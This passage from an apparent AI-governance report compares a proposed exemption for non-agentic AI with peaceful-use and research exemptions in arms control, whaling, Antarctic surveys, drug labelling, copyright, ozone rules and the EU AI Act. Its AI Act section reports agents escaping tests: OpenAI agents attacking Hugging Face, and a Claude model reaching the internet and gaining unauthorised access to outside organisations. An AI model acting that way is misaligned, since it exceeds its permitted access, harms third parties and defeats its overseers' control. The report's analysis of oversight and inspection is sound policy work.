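A flag should therefore lead to a second check. If that check has the same accuracy and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 77 per cent of the sites that fail both will be in breach. The second check has to use a different kind of evidence. A laboratory that runs its predictor over a large batch of molecules might set off two power meters for the same innocent reason, but its logs or a rerun of its declared work could clear it. Requiring two failures also means the regulator would catch about eight of the ten sites in breach instead of nine.

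It makes sense to start with the quickest check. Suppose that reviewing a site's logs takes an inspector two days and a full visit takes 20. Visiting all 58 or so flagged sites would take about 1,170 days. Reviewing their logs first and visiting only the 11 or so that still look suspicious would take about 330. With the time saved, a regulator can also make the first alarm more sensitive, which Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for hidden training to prefer.

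Challenge inspections are too scarce to be the first follow-up to a flag. If the 1,000 sites were all in one country and inspectors used that country's 20 visits on flagged sites chosen at random, they would find about three of the nine flagged breaches. They should save those visits for sites where intelligence, a whistleblower or a failed rerun has already strengthened the suspicion of a breach.

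The tenth site in breach is among the roughly 940 that raised no alarm, and fifty random visits would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Some random visits are still worthwhile, because a regulator that inspects only flagged sites never learns which breaches its instruments miss, and can only assume that the 90 per cent detection rate from the laboratory holds at real sites.

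## What peaceful-use exemptions in arms control achieved

Arms control treaties have included exemptions of this kind for more than fifty years. The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each ban a weapon but allow much the same materials for energy, industry or medicine. Governments have stretched or abused all three exemptions. How badly each exemption failed depended largely on whether inspectors had something to measure.

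### The nuclear bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, though they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to make or acquire any. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge. Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

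Article IV was therefore an incentive to join the treaty as well as an exemption. Countries without nuclear weapons wanted reactors, and many would probably have refused a treaty that denied them both weapons and reactors. Bengio and colleagues hope that non-agentic AI could similarly make a limit on agents easier to accept.

Almost every country has joined the NPT, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty isn't the only reason there are fewer, since alliances and cost also discouraged governments from building them. It isn't clear that peaceful nuclear assistance helped to limit their spread. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with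 nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, partly because such a programme attracts outside scrutiny and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

### What nuclear inspectors measure

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For uranium it depends on the share of the isotope U-235, which enrichment raises from the 0.7 per cent found in natural uranium. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched at 20 per cent or more, and a significant quantity of it contains 25 kilograms of U-235. Below 20 per cent, a significant quantity contains 75 kilograms of U-235.

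The glossary also estimates how long a well-prepared country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The table combines these estimates with the share of enrichment work already complete at each level.

| Uranium | U-235 | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Enrichment work complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.7% | 10 tonnes | 3 to 12 months | None |
| Power-reactor fuel | 5% | 1,500 kg | 3 to 12 months | 67% |
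| Lowest grade of highly enriched | 20% | 125 kg | 1 to 3 weeks | 89% |
| Iran's most enriched stock | 60% | 42 kg | 1 to 3 weeks | 97% |
| Typical weapons grade | 90% | 28 kg | 1 to 3 weeks | 100% |

The last column uses the standard formula for enrichment work. To make $P$ kilograms of product from $F$ kilograms of natural uranium, leaving $W$ kilograms of waste, a plant has to do work equal to

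$$P\,V(x_P)+W\,V(x_W)-F\,V(x_F),\qquad V(x)=(2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where each $x$ is the share of U-235. The table assumes 0.3 per cent in the waste and compares the work for equal amounts of U-235. A country that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already done two thirds of the work of making weapons-grade uranium, all of it legal.

The IAEA therefore needs to inspect often. It aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Under an IAEA rule cited in a critical analysis by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, detection time should roughly match the time needed to make a weapon's parts. A month is too long by that standard.

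Weighing is also imprecise. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could fail to notice that 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, were missing. According to the glossary, using such measurement errors to hide a theft is a known method of concealment.

The inspection system also has small exemptions. A country can ask the IAEA to exempt a few grams of material inside an instrument, for example, but safeguards apply again if anyone processes or stores exempt material together with safeguarded material. A much larger gap is that a country may take nuclear material out of safeguards to fuel naval reactors, such as those in submarines, because the NPT bans only nuclear explosives. Some naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, so inspectors could be unable to check weapons-usable material for years.

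### India's peaceful explosion

In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. Abraham and Ramana point out that a "peaceful" nuclear explosive is technically no different from a weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore bans countries without nuclear weapons from having any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose, but lets them benefit from peaceful explosions. Under Article V, a nuclear power would carry out the explosion for them, with international observation and no charge for the research behind the device.

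Nobody ever used this service. The United States and the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred peaceful explosions of their own and then gave up the idea.

India never joined the NPT, so its peaceful-use promises were in supply contracts. Canada had provided the CIRUS research reactor on condition that India use it and its products "for peaceful purposes only". The United States supplied heavy water for the reactor on similar terms in 1956. India insisted that peaceful purposes included explosives, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The United States formally reminded India of the American position in 1970, according to a cable in the US Department of State's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974). The cable also quotes a Canadian regulator's opinion from 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device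 and pass off the loss as scrap.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called the test peaceful. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists in charge, said that it had been a bomb.

The main weakness was that neither contract defined "peaceful purposes". The parties openly disagreed about the term's meaning for years, and by the time the disagreement mattered, the deliveries had already been made. A contract that explicitly banned nuclear explosives, as the NPT did, would have left India much less room to interpret the term in its own way.

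The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the suppliers' response. Kissinger, then US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. The NPT required inspections on exported materials and equipment, but it didn't cover technology as such or discourage countries from selling the most sensitive plants. Seven exporters, including the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to fill the gap. France, which had refused to sign the NPT, joined the group only after Kissinger assured it that decisions would be made by consensus, so the 1975 guidelines reflected what the most reluctant member would accept. One of the American officials behind the guidelines wrote that they closed many loopholes but couldn't stop a country from developing a bomb with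 its own technology.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about the next steps. It resumed after the discovery of how advanced Iraq's weapons programme was. The group did not add guidelines for dual-use goods (ordinary industrial items that can also help to make a weapon) until 1992, 18 years after India's nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The guidelines are still not binding, and the group later exempted India from its rule on inspections.

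### Iran's enrichment

Iran, unlike India, belongs to the treaty. Article IV protects the "research, production and use" of nuclear energy but doesn't mention enrichment. Iran says Article IV covers it, and American governments have often said it doesn't. The nuclear deal of 2015 avoided this dispute by setting limits. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021.

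Inspectors followed the build-up closely. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, of which the agency had verified 432.9. The number of significant quantities is

$$\frac{440.9\times 0.6}{25}\approx 10.6$$

so Iran had enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further. It has long said that its programme is peaceful, but no other country without nuclear weapons in the treaty has built up such a stock.

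On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The agency had reported, among other things, that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing nine days later, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

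IAEA inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites in Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for on 19 November 2026, and that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. A monthly check was about 16 months overdue. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is.

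Any member can leave the NPT with three months' notice if it decides extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In September 2026 a senior Iranian official said Iran had not decided whether to leave and that the decision would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior, top security official says* (2026).

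While inspectors had access, they could measure Iran's declared stock almost to the kilogram. But the exemption let Iran come within a few weeks of having the material for a bomb, and the inspectors could only report how close it was. The bombing then destroyed much of the programme and ended the inspections, so nobody outside Iran can say what is left.

### Chemicals for any permitted purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Without these exemptions, the treaty would have outlawed much of the chemical industry. Waterworks, for example, make water safe to drink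 with chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War.

The broad rule has remained useful. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 wasn't on any of the treaty's lists, but it was illegal because nobody could claim a permitted purpose for it. Members added Novichok agents to the lists in 2019.

The lists determine what inspectors look at. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses except as weapons, such as the nerve agent VX. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. An approved medical or research facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for such work doesn't have to declare it. A lethal dose of VX on the skin is roughly 10 milligrams, so 100 grams is in theory enough to kill 10,000 people. The limit is set to catch production on a military scale and would not stop someone from making enough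 for a murder. The rules are looser for chemicals that industry uses in bulk. A plant has to declare phosgene, a poison gas also used to make plastics, only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year.

This arrangement has achieved a lot. In 2023 the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), confirmed that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Most of the failures were outside the lists and declarations. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force dropped chlorine on towns after joining. Any limit on quantity strict enough to prevent this would also have closed the waterworks, which use chlorine to treat water. The treaty also allows challenge inspections like those in MIRI's draft, but no member requested one in its first 25 years.

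The exemption for law enforcement caused the longest argument. The convention bans tear gas in war but allows police to use it, and its text is unclear on whether they may use anything stronger. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding more than 800 people. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas. British government scientists later found traces of two drugs related to fentanyl on survivors' clothing. Some governments thought the exemption covered such drugs, and others thought it covered only riot-control agents. Members settled part of the question in 2021, when they voted by 85 to 10, with Russia opposed, that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

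### Biology without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, has the loosest exemption of the three. Under the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, members may not keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, protection or other peaceful uses. The drafters could hardly ban live pathogens outright, because vaccine makers and hospitals need them. But the treaty includes no lists or quantities and created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

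The Soviet Union helped draft the convention. While governments were still ratifying it, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for making vaccines and other medicines. Its institutes did real medical research, but they also formed a large part of a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

The exemption provided good cover for the Soviet weapons programme, because a laboratory has to grow plague bacteria and expose animals to them whether it is developing a vaccine or a weapon. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some foreign scientists found the explanation plausible. Outsiders began to learn how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes,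 defected to Britain. In 1991 British and American experts visited four of the institutes and saw equipment that seemed far better suited to weapons than to vaccines, but their hosts said it had a peaceful purpose.

Inspectors would have made the deception harder, because the plants were suspiciously large. But they would still have had no unit like the significant quantity. With enough food, bacteria that divide every half hour can grow from one gram to about a tonne in ten hours, so a limit on the quantity in the freezer means little. Members spent six years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and biodefence secrets and still not catch cheats.

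### How non-agentic AI compares

The treaties and the proposed AI exemption answer the same questions differently.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Non-agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stays legal | Energy, research and medicine | Toxic chemicals for permitted purposes | Germs and toxins for peaceful purposes | Systems that answer, predict or explain |
| Why | To persuade countries to give up the bomb | Industry depends on the same chemicals | Medicine depends on the same germs | To keep the benefits and make a limit acceptable |
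| What inspectors can measure | Weight and enrichment | Weight of listed chemicals | No agreed quantity | Training compute, but not agency |
| Who inspects | IAEA | OPCW | Nobody | Nobody yet |
| How it failed or could fail | Vague contracts; a legal stockpile close to weapons grade | Everyday chemicals; a vague police exemption | A weapons programme inside civilian institutes | A script that turns a predictor into an agent |

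The biggest difference from the nuclear case is that an AI system's agency has no unit and no agreed test. Two laboratories that test the same uranium sample will agree on whether it contains 5 or 60 per cent U-235, even if they work for hostile governments. Counting the operations used to train an AI system is more like weighing the uranium than measuring its enrichment.

The nuclear figures are more useful for judging how close a permitted system is to a forbidden one. Almost all the effort of building an agent from Scientist AI would go into the predictor, not the short script around it. A highly capable general predictor therefore resembles uranium enriched to 60 per cent, while a protein-structure predictor is closer to natural ore. The IAEA's rule that detection should be as fast as conversion would require almost continuous monitoring of the general predictor. This is a good reason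 to treat the two systems differently even though both are non-agentic, and it also supports keeping the most capable predictors at a few guarded sites.

Article V could be a model for cases such as proof search, where the useful system is an agent. Under a similar rule, a supervised laboratory would run the agent on request and hand over the proofs, and nobody else could own the agent. A proof is safer to share than the agent that found it, and anyone can check it. There is little evidence that this would work, because nobody ever tested the offer in Article V. The laboratory's owner would also have a great deal of power. France had a roughly similar concern when it hesitated to join the nuclear suppliers, fearing that the group would look like a "cartel".

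Another nuclear rule would be easy to adapt to AI. Nuclear material that is exempt from safeguards loses its exemption when it is processed together with safeguarded material. A law could likewise end a predictor's exemption as soon as someone connects the predictor to a restricted system.

The Indian and Russian cases show the risk of vague wording. "Non-agentic" is at least as vague as "peaceful purposes", so a company or government could easily interpret it broadly. The chemical treaty is the best model here because its broad rule covers new substances, while inspectors can use its lists and quantities to decide where to look. For AI, the broad rule could treat every highly capable system as an agent unless its operator shows otherwise. The lists could name tools and permissions that always require a declaration, such as running code or ordering DNA.

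### The closest precedent

An exemption for non-agentic AI currently most resembles the one in the Biological Weapons Convention. In both cases, permitted and forbidden projects use the same people, equipment and knowledge, and differ largely in what someone does with the result. Models are also even faster to multiply than germs, since anyone who obtains the weights can copy them in minutes. No international inspectorate exists for AI. A national law would be easier to enforce, because its inspectors would have legal powers that nobody outside the Soviet state had over its bioweapons organization, Biopreparat.

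Three changes would bring the AI case closer to the chemical treaty. Governments would have to agree to measure something countable instead of agency, such as the number of choices a system makes without a person. They would need an inspectorate with the right to read code and logs. Developers would also have to keep the most capable models at declared sites, because quantities and locations are of little use once copies are in circulation.

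The large chip clusters that train leading AI models are about as conspicuous as uranium enrichment plants, which makes AI easier to inspect than biology. That advantage could disappear if developers learn to train dangerous predictors on a few dozen chips, or if someone publishes the weights of one. Inspectors would then have as little to count as they had in the Soviet vaccine institutes.

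## How research exemptions in other laws were stretched

Many laws that restrict an activity exempt research on it. Governments and companies have stretched several of these exemptions, usually while doing at least some real research, which made their use of the exemptions hard to challenge.

### Whaling under research permits

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, adopted a moratorium on commercial hunting. The research exemption in Article VIII of the 1946 whaling treaty lets any member government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers the government thinks fit. The rest of the treaty doesn't apply to whales killed under such a permit, and the permit holder may sell the meat.

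Japan objected to the moratorium, withdrew its objection in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. The programme, called JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. Japan launched its successor, JARPA II, in 2005, before the IWC's scientists had finished reviewing the first one. The new programme raised the annual target from about 400 minke whales to 850 and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia took Japan to court in 2010.

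In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits for Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them. The Court accepted that the programme broadly involved scientific research. But it found that the programme's design and implementation, including the number of whales killed, were not reasonable in relation to its stated aims, partly because the actual catches differed from the planned ones.

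| Species | Annual target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 850 | 853 in the first season, about 450 in several later ones, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50 | None |

Japan kept the same aims and targets throughout, and said it could get meaningful results from the smaller catch. The Court took this as a sign that the targets were larger than the research needed. But the sample sizes for fin and humpback whales were too small, by Japan's own calculations, to provide the necessary information. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could replace some of the killing with other methods, such as taking small skin samples from live whales. The programme had no end date. After about 3,600 minke whales had been killed, it had produced two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to its stated aims.

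The Court declined to define scientific research or to judge how important Japan's research questions were. It also did not need to determine Japanese officials' motives. Officials could have aims other than research, and selling the meat was not in itself a breach. But the research alone had to justify the scale of the hunt, so a government could not kill extra whales to pay for the research.

A regulator could use much the same test for AI. Suppose a company runs 5,000 agents under an exemption for cancer research. Without having to determine the company's intent, the regulator could ask how the company chose that number, what the agents have discovered, and whether the company considered using a non-agentic system for some of the work.

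However, the Court did not apply this test until 27 years after Japan's first research plan, and Japan soon found ways around the judgment. In 2015 it started a new Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and withdrew its consent for the Court to hear disputes about living marine resources. In 2019 it left the IWC, ended the Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

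### Seismic surveys in Antarctica

The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty bans "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The Wilson Center, an American research institute, points out that the protocol doesn't define scientific research.

This matters most for seismic surveys, in which a ship fires airguns and records the echoes from layers of rock beneath the seabed. The ship may do exactly the same thing for geologists studying how continents moved apart as for oil companies looking for places where oil may have collected.

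In February 2020 Rosgeo, Russia's state-owned exploration company, announced that it had surveyed 4,400 kilometres of seismic lines in the Riiser-Larsen Sea, off East Antarctica. The company said it was assessing the area's offshore oil and gas potential, according to S&P Global. It also claimed to have found a potential 70 billion tons of hydrocarbons, or roughly 500 billion barrels, and has never retracted that claim, according to the South African news site Daily Maverick (2024). But in May 2024 Rosgeo told S&P Global that all its Antarctic work was exclusively scientific, and cited the research exemption.

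Alan Hemmings, an expert on Antarctic governance, told Daily Maverick that Russia's surveys are prospecting, a term that governments defined in a 1988 Antarctic mining pact and later abandoned along with the pact. Chatham House's *Russia’s approach to Antarctica and the Southern Ocean* also describes the expeditions as a way for Russia to learn about possible future extraction. British officials nevertheless told a parliamentary inquiry that Russia had not broken the ban, but MPs from both main parties were doubtful, according to Daily Maverick's *Russia’s Antarctic ‘prospecting’ links via SA warrant deeper scrutiny* (2024).

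Some of the data has been useful to science. A 2025 paper led by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute used measurements Rosgeo's survey ship took in 1994, Daily Maverick (2025) reports. But a Rosgeo subsidiary stopped publishing its regular expedition reports after protests against the ship in Cape Town, and the British inquiry called on Russia to disclose all its data. In 2026 Russia reported on its research for the 2024–25 season, when the ship's transponder had shown it in the Baltic, about 18,500 kilometres from where it was supposedly working. Daily Maverick (2026) concludes that the ship probably faked its location.

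No court has ruled on the surveys. Rosgeo could have trouble passing the whaling test, because the aim it announced in 2020 was to assess oil and gas. But a company that described the same voyage as a study of plate tectonics might pass, since the survey's design would suit that aim equally well. Publication is probably a better sign that a survey is research, because an oil company would normally want to keep its data secret. It would be a poor test for exempting AI, because a developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over who turns it into an agent.

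### Products for research use only

In American medicine, a seller can claim a research exemption by printing a label, whereas whaling nations had to issue permits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review a diagnostic product that is still in laboratory research if the maker labels it "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." This lets scientists buy experimental chemicals and test kits without waiting years for approval.

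Hospital laboratories bought some of these products and used them to diagnose patients. In 2011, the FDA said in draft guidance that makers should stop selling to any laboratory they knew was doing this. Laboratories objected that patients would lose tests that had no approved alternative. The FDA dropped the proposal from its final guidance in 2013 and said it would look at all the circumstances, including how the maker advertised and supported the product.

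Online sellers then used similar labels on drugs. In December 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to several of them, including Summit Research Peptides. They were selling semaglutide, the active ingredient in the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and retatrutide, which was still in clinical trials. The sellers described their products as for research and unfit for human consumption, but the FDA cited claims on their websites about the drugs' effects on people and concluded that the products were unapproved drugs despite their labels.

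The FDA could reach this conclusion because American law allows it to infer a product's intended use from evidence such as advertising, not only from the seller's stated intent. This works against a careless seller, but a more careful one could remove the health claims, keep the label and rely on customers to learn about doses elsewhere.

An AI developer could do something similar by selling a powerful predictor under terms that forbid customers from turning it into an agent. Unless someone checked what customers did with it, the developer could truthfully say that it sold only non-agentic AI, even if most of its income came from customers who ignored the terms.

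### The AI Act and agents that escape from tests

The EU's AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Recital 25, an explanatory note in the Act, gives the reason as respect for the freedom of science.

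The exemption for science is the narrower of the two. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads "sole purpose" to mean that a developer must build a system specifically for science and use it for nothing else. A general model that a company also sells would not qualify. But the exemption covers "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo notes that the word "or" leaves open whether a system can be exempt when the model inside it isn't. A company might build special laboratory software around a general-purpose model and argue that the combined system is exempt.

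The Act also doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo suggests borrowing from the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which distinguishes scientific research from research to develop a product. To count as scientific under REACH, research must be done under controlled conditions and use less than one tonne of a substance a year. Pistillo argues that scientific research on AI should likewise be laboratory-scale and properly contained. By that standard, a company that used thousands of agents to develop its next commercial model would be doing product research.

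The exemption for testing became controversial after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The European Commission's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

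Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it would be a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, also quotes an unnamed Commission official who took a different view. The official accepted that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but said it could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to the same account, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

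The Commission also told MLex (2026) in September that a company's own use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that deciding this case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption really covered models that escape.

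Pistillo's analysis gives some support to the argument about internal use. Under another recital, a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo adds that if internal use didn't count, the Act could apply to a company's weaker internal systems but miss its most capable models. As Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, the question matters for the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI's own report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in it.

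The dispute was still unresolved in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January. These could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

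Scannell seems to have the better argument about escapes, because "placing on the market" normally describes something a company does on purpose. The argument about internal use is stronger, but it depends on what else the company was doing with the model. If its engineers were already using the model for their daily work, there seems to be little reason for the Act to treat it as still in development.

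Exempting testing from a limit on agents would be a serious mistake, since the exemption could have covered the agents in both incidents. A company could also keep an agent in "testing" for years while it did useful work internally. A better rule would exempt tests only while the agent remains contained, and make the developer responsible if it gets out.

The AI Act may apply to researchers lawmakers meant to exempt. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their models online alongside a conference paper could be liable. An unpublished model inside a large company might therefore be exempt while a small model published by a university is not, because the testing exemption depends on whether a model has been released, not on how dangerous it is.

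### A research dataset in commercial products

Even when a research project clearly qualifies for an exemption, other people may use its results for something else. In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a text description. To build it, LAION had to download the images and check with software that the descriptions matched them. The photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures in the dataset and sued LAION for copying it.

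EU copyright law has two exceptions for copying works to analyse them by computer. One is for research organisations, and copyright owners can't opt out of it. The other is for anyone, including companies, unless the owner opts out. The stock-photo site that displayed Kneschke's picture prohibited automated downloading in its terms of use.

In September 2024 a regional court in Hamburg ruled that the research exception covered LAION. It reasoned that building a dataset can be scientific research even if it produces no new knowledge by itself, because researchers may use it to gain knowledge later. The court found LAION's purpose non-commercial because it gave the dataset away, even though companies could use it too. In December 2025 a higher court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It held that the general exception also applied, because he hadn't shown that software could have read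 the site's opt-out, written in ordinary language, when LAION copied the picture in 2021.

By then, companies had used the dataset extensively. Stability AI, which had helped to fund LAION's work, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Investors valued the company at about $1 billion two months after the model's release in 2022. German law denies the research exception to an organisation if a company has a decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Kneschke couldn't show that Stability AI had preferential access, since anyone could download the dataset. Publishing the dataset therefore helped LAION to qualify for the exception, and also let companies use the data.

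The rulings covered only LAION's own copying. A company that downloads the same images needs its own legal basis, such as the general exception. But LAION had already done the expensive work of finding and sorting the images. It also couldn't recall the dataset after releasing it. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse among the linked pictures. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version the following year, but people still had copies of the old one and of models trained on it.

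An exemption for Scientist AI could have the same problem. A company might use an exempt predictor to produce millions of accurate answers about how to carry out long projects, then train an agent on them. The limit would apply to the agent, but much of the work of building it would have been exempt. Article 2(6) of the AI Act expressly extends its exemption to a system's output, so copying its wording would be risky.

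### An exemption that shrank

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries had to stop producing most CFCs by 1996. But many people with asthma relied on inhalers that used CFCs to propel the medicine, and manufacturers needed time to develop replacements.

The members agreed in 1992 that a use could be exempt only if it had no feasible alternative and was either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Users also had to minimise emissions and draw on existing stocks first. A government nominated a use and an amount in tonnes for a particular year, after which any permission expired. A panel of technical experts reviewed the request, and a meeting of all the members decided whether to grant it.

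The exempted amounts fell as new inhalers became available. China, which as a developing country had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, received an exemption of about 970 tonnes for inhalers that year. Its exemption was about 180 tonnes in 2015, the last year for which it requested one. A separate scientific exemption covered small quantities of high-purity chemicals used in laboratories. As other methods became available, members removed particular uses from this exemption, including forensic fingerprinting from 2002.

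Patients in the United States paid for some of this progress because the replacement inhalers were under patent, while the old ones had cheap generic versions. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that insured asthma patients paid an average of $13.60 for an albuterol inhaler in 2004 and $25 just after the ban at the end of 2008.

CFC use might have declined without such a strict procedure, because better products were on the way. Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored goods, allows a closer comparison because the same treaty exempts it in two ways. From 2005, farmers in developed countries could use it only if their government nominated a "critical use" and the other members approved. These exemptions fell from about 16,000 tonnes in 2005 to a few dozen at most by the early 2020s. Exporters who fumigate goods to keep pests out of other countries need no such approval,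 and their exemption has no cap or end date. Use under that exemption has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year.

Part of the difference is that farmers had more alternatives than exporters, who often have to use whatever treatment the importing country requires. But the farmers' governments also had to show every year that they had looked for alternatives, which nobody had to do for exported goods.

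### Why some exemptions grew and others shrank

The table compares the cases on the points that seem to matter most.

| Exemption | Who decides whether it applies | What they look at | Can the results go to other uses? | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research whaling | The government issuing the permit, until a court ruled | Purpose; the Court added scale and design | Yes, the meat can be sold | No |
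| Antarctic research | Each government, for its own ships | Purpose | Yes, the data can guide oil exploration | No |
| Research-use-only products | The seller, unless the FDA steps in | The label, then the advertising | Yes, buyers choose how to use them | No |
| AI Act, science | The developer, then regulators and courts | Sole purpose | Unclear; the exemption covers output | No |
| AI Act, testing | The developer, then regulators and courts | Stage of development | Yes, but a product must comply once released | On release |
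| Copyright exception for research | The researcher, then the courts | Purpose and independence from companies | Yes | No |
| CFCs in inhalers | All members, on expert advice | Need, quantity and alternatives | No, each approval is for a named use | Every year |
| Methyl bromide for exported goods | Each government | Purpose | No | No |

In almost all the cases where an exemption grew or came into dispute, whoever wanted to use it first decided whether it applied. Opponents then had to collect evidence and find a court or regulator willing to act. Under the inhaler exemption, the applicant had to make its case in advance, and it got no exemption if the members couldn't agree. Annual expiry means the applicant has to make its case again each year. These rules would have made a great difference in whaling, where the IWC's scientists could comment on Japan's permits but not refuse them.

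Tests of purpose work badly because a project can have more than one purpose. Japan's whalers collected real data and sold the meat, and Rosgeo's surveys helped both geologists and people interested in oil. The AI Act addresses this by requiring research to be the sole purpose, but that can exclude too much. If a hospital used an exempt predictor for a cancer study and then asked it about a patient, it would have a second purpose and might lose the exemption. Tests of quantity and conduct avoid this problem because a regulator can count whales, tonnes or unsupervised choices regardless of the user's reasons.

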